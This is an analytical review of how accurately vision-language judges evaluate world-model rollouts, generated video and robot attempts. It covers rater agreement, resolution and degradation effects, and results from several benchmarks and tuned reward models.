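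The ratings also don't separately measure how well the judge catches a world model's failures, which matter most to a developer looking for faults. The raters compared UNIVERSE's answers with the frames, as they should have, but the paper doesn't separate clips in which WHAM carried out the controller's action from those in which it failed. If the controller input was "evade left" and the character went right, the judge has to report the move to the right. When most clips show the intended action, a judge can miss many of these faults and still have high overall accuracy.

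### What the kappa measures

Hendriksen and colleagues write in the abstract of a 2025 workshop version of the paper that the human studies "confirm strong alignment with human judgments". Part of the evidence in the main text is the overall kappa of 0.73, which measures only how consistently the two raters marked UNIVERSE's answers. If UNIVERSE had answered half the questions incorrectly and both raters had spotted exactly the same errors, kappa would have been 1.

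| Map | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa between the two raters | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The overall figure matches the unweighted average of eight values, these seven plus the 0.79 for the smaller WHAM's rollouts. The six unseen maps average 0.69.

Kappa still helps show how far to trust the ratings, and it can be roughly converted into a rate of agreement between raters. On Skygarden, 81% of UNIVERSE's answers were fully correct. If each rater marked 81% of answers fully correct, and all other ratings are treated as one category, the raters would agree by chance on 0.81² + 0.19², or about 69% of answers. A kappa of 0.91 then implies that they actually agreed on about 97%. On map G, where 78% of answers were fully correct, the same calculation gives agreement on about 86%.

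By this estimate, the raters disagreed on about 3% of answers on Skygarden and 14% on G, so the final scores on G depend much more on the adjudicator's opinion. G also has the lowest binary action accuracy, and F has the second-lowest on both measures. The clips on these maps may be harder for both people and the judge to read. If so, some of UNIVERSE's apparent errors may be on questions with no clear right answer.

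The study didn't collect the raters' own answers to the questions, so we can't directly calculate kappa between the judge and people. The accuracy figures allow a rough estimate for binary questions. If the right answers were evenly divided between "yes" and "no", chance agreement would be 50%. UNIVERSE's strict accuracy on binary action questions was 96.7% on Skygarden and 66.7% on G, so its kappa with the final human ratings would be about 0.93 on Skygarden and 0.33 on G. Under this assumption, the judge's agreement with people on G is much weaker than one might infer from the reported 0.59.

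### How new the unseen maps were

The six maps were not in UNIVERSE's tuning data, but they come from the same game. *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* (2026), which describes a faster successor to WHAM, mentions environmental hazards and interactive objects in the game, so a new map may bring new hazards as well as new scenery. The 13 characters, their movements and the eight action labels stay the same, so the study mostly tests covariate shift within one game. It doesn't test whether UNIVERSE could recognise a new character, a familiar action in another art style, or a robot arm. Hendriksen and colleagues themselves describe generalization beyond simulated environments as an open challenge.

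WHAM-1.6B had trained on gameplay from all seven maps, and *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* adds that the component that turns WHAM's predictions into images was also trained on *Bleeding Edge* footage. UNIVERSE was therefore judging video of maps that were new to it but were in the world model's training data. If a world model were tested on a map it hadn't trained on, its video would probably be less faithful, and the judge would have to handle a new environment and worse rollouts at the same time.

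## Does it stay accurate when the rollouts are worse?

UNIVERSE lost far more accuracy on poorer video than on new maps. On Skygarden, its average graded accuracy fell from 75.0% to 56.6% on actions and from 90.0% to 52.4% on characters when the rollouts came from the smaller WHAM instead of the larger one. On the six unseen maps, its action average was only 1.5 points lower than on Skygarden, and its character average was higher.

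### Three levels of quality on one map

The table shows UNIVERSE's results on Skygarden for real footage, for rollouts from WHAM-1.6B (300 by 180 pixels), and for rollouts from WHAM-140M (128 by 128 pixels).

| Skygarden video | Scoring | Action, binary | Action, multiple-choice | Action, open-ended | Action, average | Character, binary | Character, multiple-choice | Character, open-ended | Character, average |
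|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real footage | Exact match | 93.0 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 90.5 | 94.2 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 96.4 |
| WHAM-1.6B | Human, graded | 98.3 | 51.7 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 93.3 | 90.0 |
| WHAM-140M | Human, graded | 92.9 | 35.7 | 41.1 | 56.6 | 85.7 | 10.7 | 60.7 | 52.4 |

The first row isn't fully comparable with the other two, because software scored the real footage by exact match, while people rated the rollouts more leniently. Hendriksen and colleagues also removed cluttered clips from the rollouts but apparently not from the real footage. Both differences favour the rollouts, so the true drop in accuracy from real to generated video is probably larger than the table shows.

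The real-footage scores come from the judge trained for four epochs on the final mixture. The paper doesn't identify the checkpoint used in the human study, but it was very probably the same one. After one epoch on that mixture, the judge scored only 59.8% on binary character questions, while the judge in the human study scored at least 93.3% on these questions for all seven WHAM-1.6B maps.

The two WHAM rows use the same kind of rating, so the comparison between them is fairer. Each score rests on about 30 clips, so the 16-point fall on multiple-choice action questions could be chance. The falls of 34 and 33 points on open-ended questions and 73 points on multiple-choice character questions are too large to be chance.

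Character recognition held up best on new maps but declined most on lower-quality rollouts. This makes sense because characters look the same on a new map, whereas a weaker world model renders them less faithfully.

Accuracy on binary action questions shows the opposite pattern, falling by 13.9 points on the unseen maps but by only 5.4 points on the poorer video. A developer who tested only this format would conclude that new maps are the bigger problem.

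### Failures that blur can't explain

On WHAM-140M rollouts, UNIVERSE picked the right character from a list of thirteen in only 3 of 28 clips (10.7%), compared with the 7.7% expected from random guessing. Without the list, it named the right character in 17 clips. So in at least 14 clips, the frames were detailed enough for UNIVERSE to identify the character, but it failed when the question listed the names.

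The tuning mixture may be partly responsible, since multiple-choice character questions made up just 1% of it. That was enough for real footage, but an ability learned from few examples may be the first to fail when the video changes. But binary character questions were also rare, and accuracy on them fell by less than eight points. It would help to know which wrong names UNIVERSE chose. If it gave the same name for nearly every clip, the poorer video may have caused the kind of collapse that some other tuned variants showed on real footage.

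The high binary scores also warrant caution. UNIVERSE gave a fully correct yes-or-no answer about the action in 25 clips but named the action correctly in only 11. As with the earlier binary scores, wrong labels that were easy to reject or a tendency to answer "yes" could explain some of this gap.

Unclear clips had little effect on these scores. The WHAM-140M percentages are all out of 28, so the adjudicator apparently left two of the 30 clips marked unclear. Counting both as wrong would lower multiple-choice action accuracy from 35.7% to 33.3% and open-ended character accuracy from 60.7% to 56.7%. The earlier filtering could matter more, because it may have removed much of WHAM-140M's worst output before anyone rated it.

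The two raters seem to have coped fairly well with the poorer video. At least one of them marked an answer unclear in about six of the 30 clips, compared with no more than two on any WHAM-1.6B map. But their kappa was 0.79, higher than on five of the seven WHAM-1.6B maps. By the rough conversion applied earlier to Skygarden and map G, they agreed on about 90% of answers. Someone who knew the game could probably still read most of the clips, which would make many of UNIVERSE's errors real errors rather than disputes about illegible video.

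### Is resolution the cause?

Hendriksen and colleagues say the likely cause is a resolution mismatch. UNIVERSE accepts frames of 224 by 224 pixels, so WHAM-140M frames have to be enlarged and often look blurry. The vision encoder reads patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Each patch covers only 8 by 8 generated pixels in a WHAM-140M frame, but roughly 19 by 11 in a WHAM-1.6B frame, which is slightly more in total than the encoder receives.

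Lost detail probably makes characters harder to tell apart. *Res-Bench* (2025), a test of how VLMs perform as resolution changes, lists fine-grained perception among the tasks that models do worse on when they resize images to a low fixed size. PaliGemma's encoder also comes in versions that accept 448 or 896 pixels on a side, but those wouldn't restore detail that WHAM-140M never generated.

Resolution can't easily explain the first fall in the table, however. WHAM-1.6B frames contain about as many pixels as UNIVERSE accepts, yet multiple-choice accuracy on actions was 37 points lower on them than on real footage. Another possible cause is timing. The game recordings run at 60 frames per second, but the paper gives no frame rate for the rollouts. If 14 frames cover a different length of time in the rollouts, movements will look faster or slower than the ones UNIVERSE learned.

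The two world models differ in more than frame size. WHAM-140M has less than a tenth of WHAM-1.6B's parameters, and it was trained only on Skygarden, for 100,000 steps instead of 200,000. A smaller model with less training may produce faults that sharper frames wouldn't correct, such as a character whose outline changes from frame to frame or a jump that never lands.

Generated video can also carry textures typical of one generator. *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (2025) describes a judge trained only on output from the generator Wan2.1. The judge could detect poor quality in video from two other generators, HunyuanVideo and Veo3, but it transferred poorly when it scored their finished, noise-free output. The paper attributes this to overfitting on Wan2.1's "fingerprints", its characteristic fine textures and artefacts. When noise covered those textures, the judge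 relied on large structural errors such as deformed bodies, and it transferred better. UNIVERSE is a different kind of model and was trained on real game frames, but it could also have learned to depend on fine textures.

### The missing experiment

One could test the resolution explanation directly by shrinking the WHAM-1.6B rollouts of Skygarden to 128 by 128 pixels, enlarging them to 224 by 224, and asking UNIVERSE the same questions again. This would remove detail while keeping the characters, actions and generation errors the same. If multiple-choice character accuracy fell from 83.3% to near 10.7%, low resolution would be enough to explain the failure. If accuracy barely changed, the cause would have to be something else in WHAM-140M's video.

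The raters would first need to write down the right answer for each clip so that software could score both versions. Comparing the same 30 clips at two sizes would also reveal more than comparing two unrelated sets, because a few unusually hard clips would count equally toward both scores.

An even easier test would use real footage. Researchers could shrink the 8,113 validation clips and score the answers against the existing log, without any raters. They could also pass real frames through WHAM's image compressor, a VQGAN network that turns each frame into a short code and back into a picture. This would add compression artefacts without prediction errors. Testing several levels of damage, as *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) does with blur and noise in still images, would show whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly.

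None of this would require much computing. Generating the rollouts for the human study and collecting UNIVERSE's answers took just over one GPU-day.

### What damaged video does to other VLMs

*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar experiment on general-purpose VLMs. It damaged videos of driving and daily life with twelve effects, including artificial rain, defocus, motion blur and heavy compression, and asked the same multiple-choice questions about the clean and damaged versions. All 23 models lost accuracy, by 7.8 to 11.4 points.

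UNIVERSE lost more between the two WHAM models, 18 points for actions and 38 for characters. The damage may differ in severity, so these losses don't measure how fragile UNIVERSE is, but they do suggest that ordinary blur may not account for the whole loss.

Choosing a bigger model doesn't reliably help. In the Qwen3.5 family, damage lowered the 0.8-billion-parameter model's score by 10.4 points, the 2-billion model's by 11.3 and the 27-billion model's by 7.9. The kind of damage may matter more than model size. All 23 models scored lower on defocused clips than on clips with motion blur, although the two effects were applied to different sets of clips. Defocus is probably closer to an enlarged WHAM-140M frame, since both lack fine detail across the whole picture.

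A judge's accuracy on artificially degraded video is an imperfect guide to its accuracy on video that is poor for other reasons. He and colleagues also tested the models on 572 driving videos recorded in real rain, snow, fog or darkness. Gemma 4-31B beat Cosmos-Reason2-32B by 3.4 to 7.0 points under the four artificial versions of these conditions, but trailed it by 5.2 to 7.4 points under the real ones. The scenes and questions also differed between the two tests, so the change from artificial to real conditions may not be the only cause of the reversal. Even so, a developer who chose a judge by its accuracy on artificially degraded clips could easily choose the wrong one for a world model's output.

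Training on artificially damaged video can still improve accuracy on real degraded footage. He et al. tuned Qwen3.5-9B on such clips, and its accuracy on the real bad-weather and night footage rose from 76.7% to 81.1%. Some of that gain may come from practice with the style of question. They used LoRA, which had almost no effect in the UNIVERSE experiments. Their result is another reason to suspect a problem with the UNIVERSE LoRA runs.

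The settings mattered a great deal, and validation accuracy gave no warning. These are two of the runs, each of which lasted two epochs:

| Learning rate | Accuracy on artificial damage | Accuracy on real conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 87.4% | 75.0% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 87.3% | 81.8% |

Tuning with the higher learning rate left the model slightly worse on real conditions than before, even though the two runs looked equally good on artificial damage. A team that tunes a judge on shrunken game footage could run into the same problem, so it would need a small set of labelled rollouts from the actual world model to choose between its candidate judges.

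### When the video gets better

A judge can also lose accuracy because video improves. Developers often use judges as reward models, which score a generator's videos to help train it or select its best output. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) tested four of these judges on two sets of video pairs. GenAI-Bench contains two-second clips from older generators, while VideoGen-RewardBench contains longer, sharper clips from the generators of 2024. The scores are the share of pairs, excluding ties, in which the judge picked the same video as people did.

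| Judge | Older generators | Newer generators | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 71.7% | 50.2% | −21.5 |
| LiFT | 58.4% | 57.3% | −1.1 |
| VisionReward | 72.4% | 67.6% | −4.8 |
| VideoReward | 72.9% | 73.6% | +0.7 |
| Random choice | 49.8% | 50.3% | |

VideoScore's accuracy fell from a useful level to no better than chance. *VideoScore* (2024) had reported an even higher 78.5% on GenAI-Bench, so a developer relying on the published figure would not have expected the problem. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the training data. Judges trained on short, low-resolution clips may miss fine detail and long movements and put too much weight on glitches that newer generators rarely produce.

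This comparison doesn't isolate the age of the generators, because the two sets also differ in prompts and clip length. Liu and colleagues built both VideoReward and the newer test set, which may give their judge an advantage on that set. VideoReward's steady score only partly tests transfer to older video, because more than a quarter of its training videos came from generators released before March 2024. LiFT's small change is weak evidence about the effect of generator age, since LiFT wasn't very accurate on either set.

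Newer judges are trained on a wider range of video. *VideoScore2* (2025), the successor to VideoScore, had the best average on a group of outside benchmarks that included VideoGen-RewardBench, though it didn't lead on all of them. In *FIRM-Video*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used detailed checklists to score clips from more than 20 generators, at sizes from 256 by 256 to 1980 by 982 pixels. They then tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on the results, and the model's mean absolute error against human ratings fell from 1.33 to 0.78 on a five-point scale. The checklists may have contributed as much to this improvement as the variety of clips.

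Using the judge itself to flag video that is too poor to assess would let some unusable clips through and reject some good ones, because judges' quality ratings differ too much from human ratings. Zhang and colleagues asked for ratings of perceptual quality, which covers faults such as blur and flicker. GPT-5's ratings differed from the human ratings by 0.95 points on average, Gemini-3.1-Pro's by 1.44, and those of their tuned judge by 0.82.

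### What retraining recovers

A judge may do worse on new video because it is out of date or because the video is harder to judge. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated these causes for judges of text in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*.

They had weaker and stronger language models answer difficult mathematics problems. The weaker ones solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. Each test item paired a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, and the judge had to choose the correct one. The researchers trained some judges on weak answers and others on strong answers, then tested both kinds on both sets. Writing A(train, test) for accuracy, their main measures are

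loss on newer answers = A(weak, strong) − A(weak, weak)

gain from retraining = A(strong, strong) − A(weak, strong)

The loss measure was negative for all nine combinations of base model and training method. That alone doesn't prove that the judges were out of date, because a strong model's mistakes may be subtler and harder to catch. The gain from retraining was positive in all nine cases and reached 7.6 percentage points. It was measured with the test answers held fixed, so their difficulty can't explain it.

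Judges trained on strong answers were less accurate on weak answers than on strong ones in almost every case, which would not be expected if weak answers were simply easier to judge. A mismatch between training and test material therefore lowers accuracy in itself, whichever is better. The drop was smaller than when judges trained on weak answers were tested on strong ones, and the retrained judges were about as accurate on weak answers as judges that had trained on them. A developer could therefore replace an old judge with a retrained one and lose little accuracy on older material.

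These were text judges, so the size of the effect may not carry over to video, but the experimental design would. Hendriksen and colleagues tuned UNIVERSE only on real footage, so their results can't show how much of the accuracy lost on WHAM-140M rollouts a retrained judge would recover. To find out, someone would have to tune a second judge on WHAM-140M rollouts and test both judges on the same new clips.

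The main obstacle to training on WHAM's clips is that people would have to label them, because the controller log can't be used to confirm what WHAM generated. Shrinking real footage, or passing it through WHAM's image compressor, avoids this problem because the original labels stay correct. Results from He and colleagues suggest that training on deliberately degraded footage can carry over to naturally poor video, at least if the settings are chosen carefully.

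Updating a judge for stronger answers may not require starting again from the base model, either. Singh and colleagues took judges trained on weak answers and trained them further on strong ones. For two of the three base models, the updated judges were almost as accurate on strong answers as judges trained on strong answers from scratch.

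## Do other judges hold up with new robots, tasks and video generators?

UNIVERSE is one judge for a single game, but studies of robot judges and other video judges test a wider range of changes. In these studies, an unfamiliar task lowers accuracy far more than a new camera angle, extra objects in the scene or a new video generator does. None of them cleanly tests a tuned judge on a kind of robot absent from its training data.

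### New tasks, cameras and clutter

*Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* tuned Flamingo, an early VLM with three billion parameters, on recordings that people had labelled as successes or failures. It compared Flamingo with conventional networks, each designed to detect success in one setting.

Flamingo received eight frames at a time, one per second, and judged whether the agent had completed the task. In the simulated household, an attempt counted as a success if Flamingo judged the task complete in any clip of that attempt. The training set contained about 547,000 recordings. The table gives balanced accuracy. People score about 88% on this measure because they sometimes disagree with each other.

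| Judge | Familiar tasks and agents | Familiar tasks, new agents | New tasks, new agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built detector | 80.6% | 85.4% | 49.9% |
| Flamingo, tuned | 83.4% | 85.0% | 59.3% |
| Flamingo, untuned | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The new tasks involved objects, actions or arrangements that never appeared in training. In one, the agent had to arrange objects in a square, while the training tasks had used shapes such as arcs and triangles. In another, it had to hit a candle with a pillow.

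New agents alone did not lower Flamingo's score, so the new tasks must account for nearly all of the 26-point fall from 85.0% to 59.3%. Chance on this measure is 50%, so Flamingo kept only about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. The paper stresses that it still beat the purpose-built detector, which fell to chance.

The robot tests changed what the camera saw but kept the tasks the same. In the six tasks, an arm inserted or removed a small, medium or large gear. One Flamingo model judged all six, while engineers trained a separate detector for each. The researchers then switched from the front camera to the back one, or placed two pegs and a board in the scene. These are averages across the six tasks, calculated from the paper's scores.

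| Judge | Familiar view | Back camera | Extra objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built detectors | 98.3% | 65.7% | 87.6% |
| Flamingo, tuned | 89.7% | 83.8% | 88.8% |

Flamingo scored only six points lower with the new camera. The true drop may be smaller, because the familiar test set included every training recording and just 2,076 new ones, which probably raised Flamingo's score on that set.

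However, a smaller drop in accuracy doesn't make a judge the better choice. On the three removal tasks, extra objects in view reduced the purpose-built detectors' accuracy more than Flamingo's, but the detectors were still 8 to 11 points more accurate.

Everyday human video was much harder. The researchers took clips from Ego4D, a collection of first-person recordings of activities such as washing dishes and gardening, and asked whether each clip showed the person completing a given action. Flamingo's balanced accuracy was 99% on the training clips but only 62% on clips from held-out videos. Without tuning, it scored 50%.

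The held-out videos came from the same collection as the training clips, so the researchers hadn't deliberately introduced a shift. But the footage is so varied that a new video often shows a new person, room and task. Flamingo had apparently memorised its training clips and learned little that applied to other videos.

### Twenty-two judges on fourteen kinds of robot

VLMs have become far more capable since Flamingo. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 of them on 2,831 recordings of 14 kinds of robot from 23 datasets. Each VLM received the task and the video, then scored the final state from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). A score of 3 meant good progress with a major requirement unmet.

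The table gives mean absolute error, in score levels, for seven of the judges. RoboReward 8B is a version of Qwen3-VL 8B that Lee and colleagues tuned for this job. RoboArena is a collection of robot attempts that people scored.

| Judge | All datasets | RoboArena | Best dataset | Worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 1.39 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 1.59 |
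| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 | 0.21 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 | 0.28 | 1.79 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, untuned | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 1.42 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.61 | 1.44 | 1.32 | 2.73 |

Four of the 22 judges were off by more than 1.2 levels on average, which is the error a judge would have if it always answered 3 and all five scores were equally common. The models all date from 2025, so newer ones may do considerably better.

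The wide gap between each judge's best and worst dataset is more worrying than the average. Some of the gap reflects task difficulty, since the worst dataset for five of the seven judges in the table shows two arms reaching for or unfolding a towel, and a half-unfolded towel is hard to score. The gap is also partly noise, because most datasets contribute 100 recordings or fewer, and one contributes only 19.

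Neither explanation covers cases where which of two judges is more accurate depends on the dataset. On Berkeley RPT, where an arm picks and stacks objects, Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 0.40, the lowest of all 22 judges, while GPT-5's was 1.17. On a dataset where an arm pushes and turns objects without grasping them, Gemini 3 Pro's error was 1.49 and GPT-5's was 0.87. A developer therefore can't rely on the overall ranking to choose a judge for a particular robot.

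### Failures made from successes

Robot datasets contain few failures because researchers mostly record successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues drew 22 of their 23 test datasets from the Open X-Embodiment collection and gave every recording from it a score of 5. They then made failures from these recordings in two ways.

One way was to keep the video and change the task. GPT-5 mini described the video and planned tasks that the robot's actions would satisfy less well, a small Qwen3 model wrote the new instructions, and GPT-5 mini checked them. For example, if a robot put a pepper in a pot, the instruction to put it on a shelf would earn partial credit, and the instruction to clean the pot would earn none. The other way was to keep the task and cut the video off before the robot had finished.

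Neither kind of failure shows a robot dropping a cup or missing a handle. A judge can catch a changed instruction because it doesn't match the video, but a real failure usually involves the right object and nearly the right movement. Results on RoboArena, which contains real failures, suggest that this difference matters. Tuning reduced Qwen3-VL 8B's error by 26% on the Open X-Embodiment datasets but by only 9% on RoboArena, even though RoboArena supplied more training examples than any other dataset.

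Lee and colleagues also tuned the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with and without the artificial failures.

| Training data for the 4B judge | Error, all datasets | Error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| Full mixture | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| No shortened videos | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| No artificial failures | 1.45 | 0.80 |

They conclude that real failures from a single robot platform are not enough, and that a general judge needs varied artificial ones. The table also fits another explanation. Without artificial failures, every Open X-Embodiment recording in the training set had a score of 5, so the judge could learn that these robots always succeed. That would explain why the judge trained without them did worse than the untuned model.

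The test failures also came from the same procedure as the training failures, so part of the full mixture's advantage may come from recognising patterns in the procedure's instructions and video cuts. Training on the artificial failures made no difference on RoboArena's real failures.

The procedure may favour GPT-5 mini too, because that model planned and checked the artificial failures, and the people who verified the test set saw its reasoning beside each score. GPT-5 mini ranks second overall but fifth on RoboArena, behind two untuned open models.

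### Which parts of the robot test were new?

Lee and colleagues kept the task descriptions in their training and test sets separate, which tests whether a judge can handle new instructions. They didn't hold out robots or scenes. All 23 test datasets also supplied training examples, from 97 for the smallest to 7,337 for RoboArena. RoboReward 8B's low error is therefore evidence that it can judge new tasks on familiar robots.

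Even under these conditions, tuning sometimes increased the error. RoboReward 8B had a lower error than the untuned Qwen3-VL 8B on 19 datasets, the same error on one and a higher error on three. Tuning raised the error from 0.70 to 1.20 on Austin VIOLA, which shows an arm setting a table and making coffee, and from 1.09 to 1.39 on the towel dataset.

Both datasets supplied fewer than 170 training examples, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the dataset with only 97 examples had the largest improvement, from 1.42 to 0.49. The towel dataset contains two tasks, reaching for the towel and unfolding it, so the judge probably trained on one and was tested on the other. It may have judged the second task by what success looked like in the first.

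The closest thing to a test in a new scene used a real WidowX arm. Lee and colleagues trained the arm on two tasks by reinforcement learning, with the judge's score as the reward, in settings absent from the judge's training data. The robot was not new, because that data included 3,826 WidowX examples. Lee and colleagues measured success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
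|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The tuned judge could train the robot, but not as well as a person could. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored some attempts too high and others too low. It gave full marks to an attempt that left the drawer closed, and two out of five to one that opened it.

### Robot judges in a new simulator

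In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen3-VL 8B to make their judges, using samples from 24 sources, including real robots, people handling objects and two simulators. They then used the judges in a third simulator, ManiSkill3, which supplied no training data.

Wu and colleagues made three judges. One checks whether the task is complete, one estimates progress from 0 to 1, and one picks which of two frames is closer to the goal. The labels needed no human work because they assumed that progress increases steadily with time. A frame halfway through a successful recording is labeled 0.5, even if the robot spent the first half hesitating.

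On held-out test data, tuning barely changed the completion judge's score (69.4% versus 69.2% untuned). The progress judge's average error fell from 0.378 to 0.302, which is still large. If the test frames are spread evenly over each recording, as the training frames are, always answering 0.5 would give a lower error of about 0.27. The judge can still be useful for ranking frames, which a constant answer can't do.

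Wu and colleagues compared the judges with the simulator's record of success on 80 rollouts in ManiSkill3. Their main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Judge | Rollouts from the starting policy | Rollouts after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | 0.660 | 0.795 |
| Progress | 0.874 | 0.950 |

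Both columns use the same judges, so the difference comes from what the robot did. Wu and colleagues suggest that the improved policy reached successful and nearly successful states more often. If that is right, judges are less reliable on weaker policies, such as those a developer has at the start of training. The evidence is limited because 80 rollouts is a small sample and the policies' success rates differed by only a few points.

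A judge can lose accuracy simply because the robot behaves less competently. This problem is separate from blurry or distorted video, since the simulator renders both policies' rollouts equally well.

Wu and colleagues also trained a policy in ManiSkill3 with several rival judges, including the one from *Robometer* (2026), which was trained on comparisons between robot trajectories.

| Source of the reward | Success rate after training |
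|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |
| Progress judge of Wu and colleagues | 58.9% |
| *Robometer* | 57.4% |
| Untuned Qwen3-VL 8B, progress | 54.4% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |

RoboReward 8B had the lowest error on its own benchmark, but the policy trained with it here ended up slightly worse than it started. RoboReward was trained to score finished attempts and here had to score unfinished ones every ten steps, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. Wu and colleagues trained only one policy with each judge, and repeated evaluations of the same policy varied by one to three points, so the order of the judges could easily change in another run. Even the simulator's own reward added only five points, which makes it hard to tell a good judge from a mediocre one in this test.

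Their experiment with real robots produced larger differences. They collected 60 attempts at each of four tasks, had a judge score them, and retrained the policy mainly on the high-scoring attempts.

| Task | Before | Scored by untuned Qwen3-VL 8B | Scored by the tuned progress judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
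| Pull a tissue from a box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The untuned judge gave the best result on one task but made the policy worse on two others. The tuned judge improved the policy on all four tasks. Wu and colleagues used two robot platforms, but it isn't clear whether either appeared in the judge's training data, so the table can't show how much less reliable the judge is on a new robot.

### Different judges miss different errors

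VLMs differ in which errors they detect in generated video. *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 VLMs from eight model families. Its method, JudgeFit, gives each judge its own list of error types and aims to match the judge's scores to people's ratings of how physically believable a video is.

1. The judge watches a set of videos and describes any physics errors in its own words.
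2. A language model groups these descriptions into a few named error types, and the judge scores every video from 0 to 5 on each type.
3. A regression predicts people's ratings from those scores. The language model then adds, drops, merges, splits or redefines error types where the predictions are poor, and the software keeps only changes that help.

Cao and colleagues developed the lists on 200 videos and tested them on another 100. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the judge and people put the videos in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.239 with a fixed list of four areas of physics and 0.315 with a separate list for each judge.

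All 16 judges improved, but the size of each judge's gain is uncertain because there were only 100 test videos. Agreement with people remained modest, ranging from 0.138 for GLM-4.6V to 0.484 for Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning mode on.

Only the videos were new in this test. They came from the same collection as the 200 development videos, and Cao and colleagues didn't hold out any video generator for testing. The average correlation was about 0.31 on both sets, so the judges did about as well on new videos of the same kind.

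Cao and colleagues sorted the error types on all 16 lists into 24 physical concepts. Momentum, trajectory and rigidity each appeared on 15 lists and gravity on 14, but only five lists covered solid objects passing through each other, and only two covered buoyancy. A judge that does well on video of falling and colliding objects could therefore miss most of the errors in a scene with boats or running water.

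A judge that can name an error type can't necessarily detect it. GLM-4.6V and Gemini 3 Flash, both with reasoning on, each listed error types covering 18 concepts, but their ratings had correlations of 0.163 and 0.484 with people's. On average, strict judges, which reported many severe errors, agreed with people about as well as lenient judges, which reported few. But the two groups used the scale differently, so a pass mark that suits one judge may be wrong for another.

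These 16 judges are also a favourable sample. Cao and colleagues excluded LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 8B because neither reported an error in any video.

### A new generator, and then real footage

*Optimising VLM Harnesses to Localise Errors in Generated Videos* (Yadav, Kurian and colleagues, 2026) tests a judge on a video generator that it wasn't optimised for. The method leaves the VLM unchanged and optimises the program around it, called a harness. The harness chooses which frames to show the VLM, what to ask it, which other vision tools to run and which reported errors to keep. A language model writes candidate harnesses, tries them on labelled clips, revises them and merges the best.

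The labelled clips came from Spotlight, a benchmark in which people marked 1,604 errors in 600 generated videos. Yadav and colleagues optimised the program on clips from two generators, Seedance and Veo 3. They tested it on 80 other clips from those generators and on 200 clips from a third, LTX-2. A reported error counts as correct if its timing and explanation are close enough to those of an error a person marked. The score is F1, which combines the share of reported errors that are correct with the share of marked errors that the judge finds.

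| Procedure, all with Qwen3.5-9B | Familiar generators | LTX-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.141 | 0.125 |
| Best handwritten prompt | 0.173 | 0.140 |
| Program optimised on 50 clips | 0.234 | 0.213 |
| Program optimised on 200 clips | 0.241 | 0.239 |

Changing the generator had very little effect on the program optimised on 50 clips, whose score fell by 0.021. The plain prompt's score fell by 0.016 even though it had not been optimised for any generator, so the LTX-2 clips may be harder. Many of these clips share text prompts with the optimisation clips, but the program scored 0.217 on the 40 clips whose prompts were also new.

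However, the 50-clip program was already inaccurate on the familiar generators, where it found about a third of the marked errors and only one in five of its reports was correct.

Changing the VLM could lower the score more than changing the generator. Yadav and colleagues ran three separate searches on the 50 clips, then replaced Qwen3.5-9B with another VLM, Kimi-VL, in each of the resulting programs. One program kept its score, while the other two lost between 21% and 65%. A new search with Kimi-VL from the start brought the average back to 0.219. A good program, like the error lists of Cao and colleagues, seems to be partly specific to the model it was built for.

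The optimised program failed badly on another benchmark, IPV-Bench, which mixes generated clips of impossible events with real footage. Yadav and colleagues first ran the Spotlight program unchanged on IPV-Bench, then repeated the search on its clips.

| Procedure | Impossible events found | Real clips wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 51.5% | 99.0% |
| Program from Spotlight, unchanged | 52.8% | 99.5% |
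| Program optimised on IPV-Bench | 49.2% | 7.5% |
| VLM tuned with LoRA on IPV-Bench | 62.0% | 15.2% |

The Spotlight program found about as many impossible events as the program built for IPV-Bench, but it also reported an error in almost every real clip. Yadav and colleagues point out that the search on Spotlight used only clips with errors, so it never rewarded a program for reporting none. That can't be the only cause, since the plain prompt did almost as badly, and VLMs also tend to report errors when asked to find them.

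The new search fixed most of the problem with only 50 impossible clips and 12 real ones. The instructions had also changed to allow at most one error per clip and an empty answer for a plausible clip, which may account for some of the improvement.

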